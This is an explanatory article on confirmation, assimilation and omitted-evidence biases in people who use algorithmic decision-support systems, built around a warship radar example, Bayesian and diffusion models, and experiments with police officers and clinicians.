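# Assimilation, confirmation and omitted-evidence biases in the use of algorithmic decision support

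## The three biases and the systems in which they appear

A decision-support system is software that filters, ranks, predicts or recommends while a person makes the final decision. Air-defence crews, doctors, judges and benefit officers all work with such systems. Users have often formed a view of the situation before they see the software's output, and that view affects how they use it. They tend to look for and trust what supports their view (confirmation bias). They reinterpret contrary information until it fits (assimilation bias), and they judge as if the information on display were complete (omitted-evidence bias).

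In a hypothetical case, an operator aboard a warship has one minute to classify an aircraft that has just appeared on radar. It is an airliner running late, but the morning briefing warned of an attack, so she starts out believing it is hostile. Her display shows the aircraft's speed, heading and altitude, along with the label "probable hostile" from a classification program.

The operator shows confirmation bias if she spends the minute on speed and heading, both of which fit an attacker, treats the program's line as conclusive, and never opens the list of civil flights two clicks away. She shows assimilation bias if she sees that the aircraft is climbing, which she would not expect of an attacker closing on the ship, and decides that the pilot must be gaining height for a dive. She accepts the reading but changes what it means to fit an attack. She shows omitted-evidence bias if she opens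 the list of flights, which leaves out the day's delays without a notice on the screen, finds no match, and concludes that no airliner can be there. Asking what the list leaves out might have prevented this mistake, which closer study of the same screen could not.

Automation bias means accepting a computer's output without looking for contradicting information, or despite having it, and requires no prior belief. An operator who came on watch with no opinion, read "probable hostile" and acted on it would show only this bias. One way to tell automation bias from confirmation bias is to imagine the program changing its answer to "probable civil". An operator with automation bias would follow the new answer, while one with confirmation bias would find a reason to doubt the program.

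### Two meanings of assimilation

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems, defined two of these biases in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). Confirmation bias occurs when people seek out information that supports a prior belief and discount information that does not. Assimilation bias occurs when people interpret new information that contradicts their mental model in a way that makes it fit the model. A mental model is a person's working picture of the situation, or of how the system behaves, which they use to predict and explain events. Cummings was writing about military and aviation settings, and drew partly on an experiment in which operators redirected missiles in flight.

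For assimilation bias, she cites John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson's *Paradox of the Active User* (1987), which is about office software rather than combat. Carroll and Rosson wanted to know why people who use such software every day learn so little of what it can do. Part of their answer was that people apply what they already know to whatever is new. *Actively Learning To Use A Word Processor* (Carroll and Mack, 1982) had already examined this reliance on prior knowledge in new users. Someone who thinks of a word processor as a better typewriter gets started quickly, because much of the comparison holds, but makes mistakes where it doesn't.

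In its original sense, assimilation is a habit with both benefits and drawbacks, and the mental model is of the machine. Cummings extended the term to mental models of the outside world and to information that contradicts them. The extension is reasonable, but the claim that operators misread contrary evidence in an emergency needs separate evidence, because research on office workers and their software cannot establish it.

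Social psychologists use a similar phrase, "biased assimilation", for something else. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates, some for capital punishment and some against it, two purported studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. One study seemed to confirm their beliefs and the other to contradict them. Both groups rated the results and procedures that agreed with them as more convincing and reported corresponding shifts in their beliefs, so the same mixed evidence could push the groups further apart.

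The students in this experiment could understand what the unwelcome study claimed and still judge it to be poor work. Similarly, an operator aboard the warship might see altitude data showing the aircraft climbing and decide that the data are bad. An operator with assimilation bias would instead accept the data and interpret them as evidence of an attack. The effect that Lord and colleagues measured therefore belongs under confirmation bias, which covers how people trust and weight evidence as well as how they look for it.

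Later work supports the biased ratings more firmly than the polarization. In four studies using essays on two controversial issues, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, which correlated with self-reported attitude change. They also found polarization on capital punishment, but this too was self-reported, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of attitudes measured before and after. A 1996 follow-up, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who started neutral and formed a view. It found that genuine polarization occurred but was infrequent.

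*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) examines how the lopsided ratings arise. In two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. This form of the bias takes time, so an operator with only a minute may have no chance to build a refutation. It is an open question whether she would then accept the contrary reading or skip it.

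### Testing only what one expects

Many psychologists use "confirmation bias" more broadly than Cummings does. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, applies it to both seeking and interpreting evidence, which would make assimilation bias a form of it. Distinguishing the two is useful in practice because putting more evidence on the screen may help someone who never looked for it but do nothing for someone who will reinterpret whatever appears there.

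Nickerson also distinguishes a motivated form, in which people defend beliefs they want to keep, from an unmotivated form, in which they have no stake in the answer. The best-known evidence for the unmotivated form comes from a number puzzle in Wason's *Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). Wason told people that the triple 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it. They proposed other triples, learned whether each one fitted, and announced a rule once they felt confident. The rule was "increasing numbers", but people typically guessed something narrower, such as "increasing by two", and tried triples like 6, 8, 10, which always fitted. Only six of the 29 participants reached the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

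Nobody in that experiment stood to gain from "increasing by two" being true. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, attribute the result to a positive test strategy, in which people test cases that they expect to have the property in question. Whether this misleads them depends on how their guess relates to the true rule. If H is the set of cases that fit the guess and T is the set that fit the true rule, a positive test draws a case from H and can only reveal a false positive, which is a member of H that lies outside T. A negative test draws a case from outside H and can only reveal a false negative, which is a member of T that the guess has left out.

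In Wason's task, every triple that fits the guess also fits the true rule. Positive tests, which try triples that fit the guess, therefore always come back "yes", and only a triple that doesn't fit the guess but does fit the rule, such as 2, 4, 7, can reveal the error. When the guess is broader than the rule, only positive tests can reveal the error. Klayman and Ha conclude that positive testing is a good all-purpose heuristic, which people fall back on when they lack specific information about the task or when the mental demands are high. People seem willing to test more widely when they have enough tests available and no pressure to answer quickly.

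The same logic applies to anyone who checks a system's work. A fraud investigator who opens only the accounts that the software has flagged is running only positive tests. He will learn how often an alert is false, but not how much fraud the software misses. A long run of correct alerts may make him overconfident in the software, even if he has no wish for it to be right.

A person's choice of test does not by itself reveal their motive. Wetherick made this objection to Wason in 1962. In Nickerson's example, a person who proposes 3, 5, 7 may be looking for support for "increasing by two" or trying to eliminate "even numbers". Changing the task can also improve people's results without changing their strategy. In a version that Klayman and Ha describe, the experimenters labelled each triple "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". People ran even fewer negative tests than usual but did much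 better, because they treated each class as a hypothesis and ran positive tests of both. Similarly, an operator who treats "airliner" as its own hypothesis, rather than just as "not hostile", has a reason to open the list of civil flights.

Another mistake is to consider only how well the evidence fits the favoured hypothesis. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that 80 per cent of attackers approach above a certain speed, and that 70 per cent of airliners on this route do too. A fast approach fits "hostile" well, but the ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, so the reading should barely change the operator's judgement. Nickerson reports Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom's argument that much of what researchers have called confirmation bias consists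 of this neglect of the alternative hypothesis.

### Evidence that nobody has shown

Omitted-evidence bias goes by several names. Psychologists usually call it "omission neglect" or "insensitivity to missing information", and Daniel Kahneman's phrase "what you see is all there is" describes much the same tendency. It is unrelated to omitted-variable bias in statistics, which is an error in an estimate and can arise even when no one views the output.

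Omitted-evidence bias is being more confident than the visible evidence warrants, or treating missing information as evidence against something, as when an operator takes absence from an incomplete list as proof that no airliner is there. Deciding without a relevant fact is not in itself a mistake, since people often have no choice. Some missing facts are unobservables, meaning facts relevant to the outcome that the algorithm does not receive, though the person may know some of them. If the operator hears a radio call that the classification program cannot process, the call can affect the decision only through her. If the operator and the program both lack a fact, neither can correct the other's omission.

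### What the software does, and the errors that follow

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts regardless of the human. Decision support covers the low and middle levels. Filtering is near the low end, while systems that let a person veto the computer's action are close to the point where the person stops deciding.

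| What the system does | In the aircraft case | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Hides tracks that it scores as irrelevant | Judge the visible tracks and remember that others exist |
| Ranks | Lists "attacker", "patrol aircraft" and "airliner" in order of probability | Choose among them, or think of a fourth |
| Recommends | Displays "probable hostile" | Accept the answer or look further |
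| Acts on consent | Prepares to fire and waits for approval | Approve or refuse |
| Acts unless the operator objects | Fires at the end of a countdown | Find a reason to stop it in time |

Omitted evidence is hardest to notice when software filters information, though filtering seems harmless because it produces no conclusion about the aircraft. When a system acts after a countdown unless the operator vetoes it, its answer becomes the default, and the operator must find any contrary evidence before time runs out.

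Researchers on automation sort the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows a system's wrong recommendation. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that automation bias leads to both kinds of error when the aid is imperfect, affects both experts and novices, and can influence teams as well as individuals. It also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. Later trials of remedies provide evidence on this strong claim. The review connects automation bias with complacency, which arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

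An omission error can occur without omitted-evidence bias. If an operator ignores an altitude reading because no alarm has sounded, she makes an omission error even though the evidence is on her screen.

### The recommendation as belief and as evidence

A recommendation can influence an operator before or after she has formed a view. If the system labels an aircraft "probable hostile" before she has formed one, she takes the label as her hypothesis. She then tests it as people ordinarily do, by looking for the things a hostile aircraft would do, which tends to confirm the system's guess. If she already thinks the aircraft is hostile, she is likely to treat the same label as a second opinion in her favour. But if the system used the same radar return that she has just read, its agreement adds little evidence, and if it makes the same mistake that she does, the result is false confirmation,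 in which the system reinforces her error.

The two routes also lead to opposite predictions about disagreement. A person who took her hypothesis from the system will tend to follow it too far, while one who arrived with a firm view will tend to follow it mainly when it agrees with her, a pattern researchers call selective adherence. When the person and the system agree, both operators decide "hostile", so a record of only the recommendation and the final decision cannot distinguish the two routes, and somebody has to find out what the person thought beforehand.

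That requirement affects what researchers can conclude from the available evidence. Controlled experiments meet it most easily, because researchers can ask for a first judgement, then decide at random whether the system agrees, and so identify what the recommendation changed. But their participants are often students or online workers for whom a wrong answer has few consequences. Field studies follow professionals whose decisions have real consequences, but seldom record a first judgement. If a caseworker overrides a risk score, they may be biased or may have information that the algorithm lacks, and researchers may be unable to tell which from the files.

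Researchers can use formal models to work out what a person who used all the evidence properly would do, and so how much disagreement with a system is reasonable. Without that baseline, it is easy to call every override, or every acceptance, a bias. These models cannot show how people actually behave.

Accident investigators, including those who study misidentifications of aircraft, can reconstruct minute by minute what was on the display and what the crew said. Their findings can show that a sequence of errors is possible but not how common it is, because they rarely examine the days when the same reasoning happened to give the right answer, and because they already know the outcome when they begin to interpret the events.

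Trials of remedies directly test a change, such as presenting information in a different order or prompting people to consider what is missing. If errors fall, there is good reason to adopt the change, but weaker support for the theory behind it. For example, a prompt about missing evidence might reduce errors simply by making people slow down.

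## Formal models: what an unbiased user would do

In these models, an unbiased user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She multiplies her prior odds that a hypothesis is true by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. If the operator aboard the warship begins 60 per cent sure that the aircraft is hostile, her odds are 1.5 to 1. A fast approach, with its likelihood ratio of 1.14, raises them to 1.71 to 1, or 63 per cent. Hardly anyone does this calculation at a console, but it shows how much the reading should change her belief.

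The rule covers only what the user should believe, and what she should do also depends on how bad each mistake would be. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model a manager deciding whether to hire. She should hire when the probability that hiring is right exceeds the loss from wrongly hiring divided by the sum of the losses from wrongly hiring and wrongly rejecting. By the same rule, if shooting down an airliner is nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, the operator should fire only when she is more than 90 per cent sure that the aircraft is an attacker.

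### Agreement between the user and the system

Suppose that a user answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time and a system does so 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the system is no more likely to fail on the cases that the user gets wrong than on the rest. Out of 100 cases:

| Independent errors | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 56 | 14 |
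| User wrong | 24 | 6 |

They agree in 62 cases and are right in 56 of those, so an answer they agree on is correct 90 per cent of the time. But a person and a program that read the same radar return will often fail on the same cases. Suppose that both are wrong together in 15 cases out of 100, while each remains as accurate overall as before:

| Overlapping errors | System right | System wrong |
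|---|---|---|
| User right | 65 | 5 |
| User wrong | 15 | 15 |

Now they agree in 80 cases and are right in 65 of them, or 81 per cent, which is barely better than the system's 80 per cent on its own. A user who still assumes independence believes that she is 90.3 per cent likely to be right, so she expects about one error in ten but makes nearly two. Her estimate just exceeds the threshold for firing in this example, so she would fire when she should wait. Radiologists in an experiment described in the next section also assumed independence when they used AI output.

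Assuming independent errors also distorts what she learns from disagreement. With independent errors, her own answer would be right in 14 of the 38 disagreements, or 37 per cent. With overlapping errors, it is right in only 5 of 20, or 25 per cent. She is therefore overconfident in her first answer whether or not the system agrees with her. Her average confidence in that answer should stay at 70 per cent after she consults the system, because the rises after agreement and the falls after disagreement should cancel out, but it will be about 80 per cent.

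This mistake causes the same harm as confirmation bias, but a user can make it without favouring agreeable evidence, because she doesn't know that she and the system share a source. It becomes confirmation bias when her scrutiny depends on the system's answer, for example if she asks where the system got its data only when she disagrees with its answer.

### Contrary readings that count as support

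*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) provides the standard model of assimilation bias. It uses the term "confirmatory bias", but it models the reinterpretation of contrary information. A person initially considers two hypotheses equally likely, then receives a series of signals, each of which points to the truth with probability θ. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis he currently favours, he misreads it as support with probability q. He is unaware of this and applies Bayes' rule correctly to the signals as he perceives them.

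Suppose the user has come to favour the false hypothesis. A share 1 − θ of the signals actually support it, and he misreads a further share qθ as supporting it, so he perceives support with probability (1 − θ) + qθ. This exceeds one half when q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), which is about 0.29 for signals that are 70 per cent accurate.

Suppose an operator wrongly believes that an airliner is hostile, and misreads 40 per cent of the readings that contradict this belief as supporting it. If 70 of every 100 readings indicate an airliner and 30 indicate an attacker, she misreads 28 of the 70, so she perceives 58 readings for her belief and 42 against it. More evidence will tend to make her more confident in her false belief. If she misread only 20 per cent, she would perceive 44 for and 56 against, and would eventually change her mind.

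With q at 0.4, a user whose perceived evidence favours the wrong hypothesis by one reading has a 72 per cent chance of getting back to even by luck at some point. With a lead of five readings, the chance is 20 per cent. Rabin and Schrag's formula implies that a user who starts undecided and receives unlimited readings ends up certain of the wrong hypothesis about 13 per cent of the time. If a mistaken briefing has already made her 70 per cent confident in it, which is equivalent to one reading, the figure rises to 37 per cent.

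Rabin and Schrag expect the same qualitative results if people overlook contrary evidence instead of misreading it. However, an operator who skips contrary readings must skip more than 57 per cent of them before most of what she notices supports a false belief, which is exactly twice the threshold for misreading. Other things being equal, assimilation does more harm than inattention because skipping a reading only removes evidence against her belief, while misreading it also adds evidence for that belief.

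In the model, a biased person's best guess is still right more often than wrong. Someone who has only recently changed his mind may even be underconfident, because he was misreading evidence for his new view while he held the old one. But a mixed record can badly mislead him. In one of Rabin and Schrag's examples, the signals are 75 per cent accurate and the person misreads 95 per cent of those that contradict his current view. After perceiving five signals for A and two for B, he is 96 per cent sure of A. An observer who knew about his bias would put A at only 38 per cent, because he probably read the two signals for B correctly but may have misread most of the five for A. Such mixed records are rare when the bias is this strong.

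For simplicity, the model assumes that q is the same however strongly the person holds a belief, and it gives no estimate of q for real operators. It also treats every misreading as an error, although it is often sensible to interpret an unclear signal using what one already knows. In Rabin and Schrag's example, a teacher marking an ambiguous answer may reasonably let her opinion of the student guide the mark, but she counts that opinion twice if she then treats the mark as new evidence of the student's ability.

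*Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2013) models this double use. Its decision-makers apply Bayes' rule to interpret each ambiguous signal, then keep the interpretation and discard the signal. This saves effort, and is even optimal for people who care little enough about the future, but the record no longer shows that the signal was ambiguous. An operator who logs "manoeuvring to attack" instead of "climbing" does the same thing, and the next person to read the log may mistake her guess for an observation.

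### What silence is worth

Omitted evidence calls for a different calculation, because here the user has to interpret the absence of an alert. Suppose that a hazard is present in 10 per cent of cases, and that a system detects 80 per cent of hazards and gives false alarms in 10 per cent of safe cases. Out of 1,000 cases:

| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |

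The system stays silent in 830 cases, of which 20 are hazardous, so silence lowers the estimated risk from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent. But if the relevant data never reached the system, it would have been silent whether or not the case was hazardous, and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. A user who assumes a risk of 2.4 per cent in both situations underestimates the second risk by a factor of four.

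The user usually won't know whether the system received its data. Suppose that the data fail to arrive in a quarter of cases, for reasons unrelated to the hazard. The system is then silent in 3,490 of 4,000 cases. Of these, 160 are hazardous, so the right estimate of the probability of a hazard after silence is 4.6 per cent. The quarter of cases that the system never examined contains 100 of those 160 hazards. An unbiased user needs to know how often data go missing or, better, whether they are missing now. She doesn't need to know what the missing data would have shown.

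The reason data are missing can matter too. If data go missing in 20 per cent of hazardous cases but only 10 per cent of safe ones, perhaps because attackers switch off their transponders, then missing data raise the probability of a hazard to 18 per cent.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, an algorithm can recommend acting, recommend not acting, or make no recommendation. If a screen stays blank both when the system has found nothing and when it has checked nothing, the user cannot tell the last two apart. In the model, the person may also have information that the algorithm lacks, and the best decision combines it with the algorithm's data. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore split the expected result into the result if the person followed every recommendation and the gain or loss from her departures.

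### When discounting the system is rational

A user who distrusts a system because it contradicts her may be reasoning correctly, and this is the hardest objection to measuring these biases. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, apply this point to news in a model where a Bayesian consumer who is unsure of a source's quality rates it more highly when its reports match what she expected.

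The same holds for a new classification program. Suppose an operator has good grounds for being 90 per cent sure that an aircraft is an airliner, and thinks the program is equally likely to be good (right 90 per cent of the time) or worthless (right half the time). If the program labels the aircraft hostile, her confidence that it is good should fall from 50 to 26 per cent, because a good program would contradict her in 18 per cent of such cases and a worthless one in 50 per cent. If it labels the aircraft an airliner, that confidence should rise to 62 per cent. Trusting a system more when it agrees with the user is therefore not always a bias.

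Even so, the contrary label should reduce her belief that the aircraft is an airliner from 90 to 79 per cent. If she had known that the program was good, the label should have reduced it to 50 per cent. Her doubts about the program justify changing her belief less, but not leaving it unchanged. The argument also depends on her initial belief being well founded. If the 90 per cent came from a rumour, she should not use it to judge the program.

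Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two unbiased people can see the same evidence and move in opposite directions. In their example, two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has, and both become surer after seeing the same high cholesterol result. This can happen if cholesterol also depends on blood sugar and the doctors disagree about the patient's blood sugar. It could not happen if cholesterol depended only on the disease and the doctors agreed how. Suppose, for example, that the chance of high cholesterol is 80 per cent with disease 1 and low blood sugar, or with disease 2 and high blood sugar, and 20 per cent otherwise. A doctor who is 90 per cent sure that the patient's blood sugar is low should consider the result nearly three times as likely with disease 1 as with disease 2. A colleague who is 90 per cent sure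 that it is high should conclude the reverse.

They apply the same idea to the death-penalty experiment of Lord and colleagues. A student might assume that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most of them disagree with him. He would then expect a study opposing his view whatever the truth, and would find a supporting study more surprising and so more informative. A mixed pair of studies could therefore reasonably strengthen his view. This shows that a rational person could respond as the students did, but not that the students made these assumptions or were rational. In earlier simulations, *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009) found such divergence of beliefs relatively common among the Bayesian models it considered, but those simulations didn't test how people reason either.

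Researchers can separate rational discounting from bias only if they know what the person assumed before the evidence arrived. They could ask the operator in advance how often attackers and airliners climb as they approach. If she says that attackers seldom climb and then treats a climb as a sign of attack, her earlier assumptions don't justify that conclusion. Researchers can also remove her doubts about the system's quality by showing her its record on many cases with known answers. This largely removes Gentzkow and Shapiro's reason for discounting, so if she still gives less weight to advice that contradicts her view than to equally accurate advice that supports it, bias is the better explanation.

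Assigning the first belief at random also helps. People who already disagree about the death penalty may also differ in how they read studies, so Rabin and Schrag prefer a 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross to that of Lord and colleagues. Darley and Gross told some students that a nine-year-old girl came from a well-off family and others that she came from a poor one. Some of each group then watched the same video of her answering questions with mixed success. Among students told that her family was well-off, those who saw the video put her reading level at 4.67 school grades, against 4.29 for those who did not. Among students told that her family was poor, the figures were 3.71 and 3.90. Random assignment rules out a prior difference between the students, though the family background might still have led them to different assumptions about, for example, how hard the questions were.

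Another test for bias is whether users' opinions drift predictably. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that on standard Bayesian assumptions a person's opinion must match her estimate of her future rational opinion. If researchers can predict that users will grow more confident in their first answers on average, as in the example where 70 per cent became 80, the users are violating this requirement. But Dorst argues that predictable divergence can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious. The drift test is therefore most convincing for clear signals of known accuracy, which also leave the least room for reinterpretation.

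### Weight of advice, and the decision to use it at all

Experiments on advice usually measure how far people move by the weight of advice, which is the final estimate minus the first, divided by the advice minus the first. If a user first puts a risk at 40 per cent, the system estimates 80 and her final estimate is 50, her weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative value means she moved away from it.

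Whether a weight of 0.25 on the system's estimate is too low depends on the errors of both the user and the system. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is the user's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. For a user whose errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and a system with one of 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises to 1, so the user should ignore her own estimate. Weight of advice measures influence, and it can't identify a bias without figures like these.

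The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. Suppose the user starts at 78 and the system says 80. If she ends at 83, her weight of advice is 2.5, and if she ends at 75, it is −1.5, though a slight slip on a slider could produce either. If she starts at exactly 80, the formula divides by zero. Researchers usually cap the values at a magnitude of 1, while Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, capped them at 5 to capture people who became more confident than the advice. Neither cap helps researchers study false confirmation, where the system agrees with the user and what matters is how sure she becomes, so they have to ask for her confidence separately.

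Different behaviour can also produce the same average. A mean weight of 0.4 might come from everybody moving two-fifths of the way towards the advice, or from 40 per cent adopting it and the rest ignoring it. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that many people don't move at all, and proposed a two-stage "activation-integration" model in which a person first decides whether to use the advice, then how far to move.

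In this study, online participants judged the period of paintings, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic and whether someone had a high income. They answered on a slider, saw advice, and answered again. The advice was the same whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from people, and in the main experiments both groups learned that the source was 80 per cent accurate. Participants moved the slider by more than the width of its knob in only 34 to 54.5 per cent of cases. The AI label raised that rate by about six percentage points on three of the tasks and lowered it by about six on sarcasm, where most people expected humans to do better. Among participants who moved the slider, the label did not significantly affect how far they moved it.

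So beliefs about the source seemed to affect whether people used the advice but not how much they used it. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to move and tended to move less. When the advice favoured the answer they had already given, the odds of moving were about a fifth as high, partly because people near the end of the slider had no room to go further. Agreement also had a large positive effect on the measure of how far people moved, but this can't show that people favour advice that agrees with them. Vodrahalli and colleagues scored movement towards the original answer as positive and movement away from it as negative, so the effect would be positive even if people moved equally far in both directions.

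They also tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The dermatologists changed their judgements in about 30 per cent of cases, whether the advice was labelled as AI or human. Those with more experience changed their judgements less often, but experience had no clear effect on the size of the change. Accuracy rose from about 68 to 74 per cent with advice that was 83 per cent accurate, so the doctors would have done better on these images by always following it. In a clinic, they could also have examined the patient.

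### Haste and a biased starting point

Bayes' rule doesn't determine when to stop collecting evidence, a choice that becomes important when time is short. In sequential-sampling models, a person keeps a running tally of evidence as it arrives, some of it misleading, and answers when the tally reaches the threshold for one answer or the other. In the best-known version, the diffusion decision model, the rate at which evidence accumulates reflects how well she can tell the alternatives apart. A higher threshold reflects more caution, and the starting point reflects any leaning she had before seeing the evidence.

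An operator in a hurry sets a lower threshold for deciding, so her starting point matters more. Suppose that each reading is 70 per cent accurate and moves the tally by one step. A cautious operator who starts at zero and waits for a lead of four is wrong 3 per cent of the time, or 8 per cent if she starts one step towards the wrong answer. A hurried operator who stops at a lead of two is wrong 16 per cent of the time from zero, and 41 per cent if she starts one step towards the wrong answer. A false briefing that shifts the starting point by one step therefore raises the error rate by about 5 percentage points for the cautious operator and 25 for the hurried one.

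This can happen even if she misreads nothing, and the one-step start may be reasonable. If briefings of this kind are right 70 per cent of the time, an unbiased user should start exactly one step towards the briefing's conclusion. She will do worse on days when the briefing is wrong and better on other days. The start is a bias only if it goes further than the briefing's accuracy justifies.

In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) looked for both effects in 37 students and 19 pathologists. Participants sorted images of white blood cells into normal cells and the "blast" cells associated with acute leukaemia. In some blocks they had five seconds and were told to be accurate, and in others they had one second and were told to be quick. In a third kind of block, a red dot before half of the images signalled that a blast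 cell was likely, and participants knew that the signal was right 65 per cent of the time.

When Trueblood and colleagues fitted the diffusion model, the speed instructions mainly lowered the threshold, and the dot shifted the starting point slightly towards "blast". Both effects appeared in pathologists and students, although the pathologists were better at telling the cells apart. A simpler analysis that ignored response times found little effect of the dot, so the evidence for the shift rests largely on the diffusion model. The study tested haste and the dot in separate blocks, so it supports each half of the account but does not test whether the two compound each other, as they do in the arithmetic. Testing that would require experiments that combine a deadline with a misleading cue.

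## Experiments in which the system agrees or disagrees with the user

In these experiments, a person judges a case, a system gives advice that matches or contradicts that judgement, and researchers measure whether the person accepts the advice, how much they trust it or how confident they are afterwards. In many of them, the system is a mock-up and the researchers write its advice themselves, so they can decide when it agrees with the person. Some researchers record the person's first judgement, while others infer it from what people in that job usually think.

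### Police officers, psychologists and teachers

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three written scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each one, the officer chose between two locations for intercepting the fleeing suspects, and a mock predictive-policing system recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to infer which location experience would favour. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to leave by motorway in a fast car. In a 2×2 design, the system recommended either the expected location or the other one, with or without a short explanation.

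Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Recommendations that matched their own judgement averaged about 5.3, with or without an explanation. Contradictory ones averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The estimated effect of a match was 0.38 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), or roughly a third of a standard deviation, and explanations had no significant effect. Contradictory recommendations still averaged above the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

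A match probably had only a small effect on what officers did. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of following the recommendation. If a match affected decisions only through trust, it would raise those odds by about 10 per cent.

The inferred first judgement was also only roughly right. Officers rated matching recommendations about one point out of seven closer to their own professional judgement than contradictory ones, so some of them probably agreed with advice that the researchers had classed as contradictory. This would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. But among officers who received no explanation, those given matching advice reported more trust in technology generally than those given contradictory advice, which could have inflated the measured effect.

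In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental-health professionals and psychology students diagnosed a patient from a written description, then saw a mock AI system's assessment and its triage recommendation, which covered how urgently the patient needed care and what kind. They were more inclined to trust and accept the system's advice when it agreed with their diagnosis. Participants who claimed more expertise were also more sceptical when it disagreed. Their scepticism might be justified, because real experts have better grounds for keeping their own diagnoses, but people who claim expertise are not necessarily accurate.

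Teachers seem to react in a similar way, though the evidence is weaker. Nazaretsky, Cukurova and colleagues (2021), in *Confirmation Bias and Trust*, reported the opinions of science teachers who had tried several AI tools for schools, but did not run a controlled comparison of matching and contradictory advice. The teachers were reluctant to accept recommendations that contradicted what they knew about their students. They also expected the software to be absolutely correct, even when grading open-ended questions that may have no single right answer. That expectation is unreasonable, but their reluctance may be reasonable when they have information that the software lacks, such as that a student was ill on the day of a test.

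### Why acceptance alone cannot show bias

Users can accept advice that matches their own answer without changing that answer. Suppose that the operator aboard the warship covers the classification program's output with a sheet of paper and decides alone. She will be recorded as accepting the program's advice whenever it happens to match her decision and as rejecting it whenever it does not. Her acceptance rate will be 100 per cent when the program agrees with her and zero when it disagrees, which looks like the most extreme confirmation bias possible even though she never read the advice.

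Even an unbiased user would accept matching advice more often than contradictory advice. If a system is right more often than chance, its agreement gives her no reason to change her answer, so she should accept all matching advice. She should accept contradictory advice only when it outweighs her own evidence. She would accept both kinds equally often only if she always followed the system, which is also a mistake unless the system is far better than she is.

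Trust ratings don't solve the problem, because a user with good reason to believe her first answer can also have good reason to distrust a system that contradicts it, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model.

Guidance from Health Education England, the former training body of the National Health Service, distinguishes confirmation bias from "rejection bias". Clinicians show confirmation bias when they uncritically accept AI output that agrees with their intuition, and rejection bias when they dismiss output that contradicts it without due consideration. Both definitions depend on how carefully clinicians thought about the advice, which acceptance rates don't measure.

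Researchers can assess reliance better if they know the right answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as relying on an AI system when it is correct and disregarding it when it is incorrect. By this standard, users err when they reject correct advice that contradicts their first answer, and when they follow wrong advice. Even careful users will make some of these errors because they cannot know in advance when the system is right. Researchers therefore need to work out how many errors a careful user would make. To study false confirmation, they also need to record users' confidence.

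### Confidence after agreement

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence as well as changes of answer. The 81 participants, mostly under 35 and recruited at an event or through the researchers' own networks, each read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a spoken AI recommendation, then chose and rated again. The advice was scripted to confirm each person's first choice in four cases, selected at random, and contradict it in the other four. Half of the cases used a human-like voice and half a machine-like one.

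Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of cases when the system contradicted them and in 1.2 per cent when it confirmed their diagnosis. Confirmation raised their average confidence by 0.96 points, while contradiction lowered it by 0.09. They took an average of 6.0 seconds to decide after a contradiction and 2.7 after a confirmation. The voice did not significantly affect any of these results, although participants found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy.

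Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias alone could explain the changes of diagnosis, because people who simply defer to an AI will change their answer only when it disagrees. But they argue that deference can't explain the confidence ratings, because someone who weighed both kinds of advice equally would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they gained after a confirmation.

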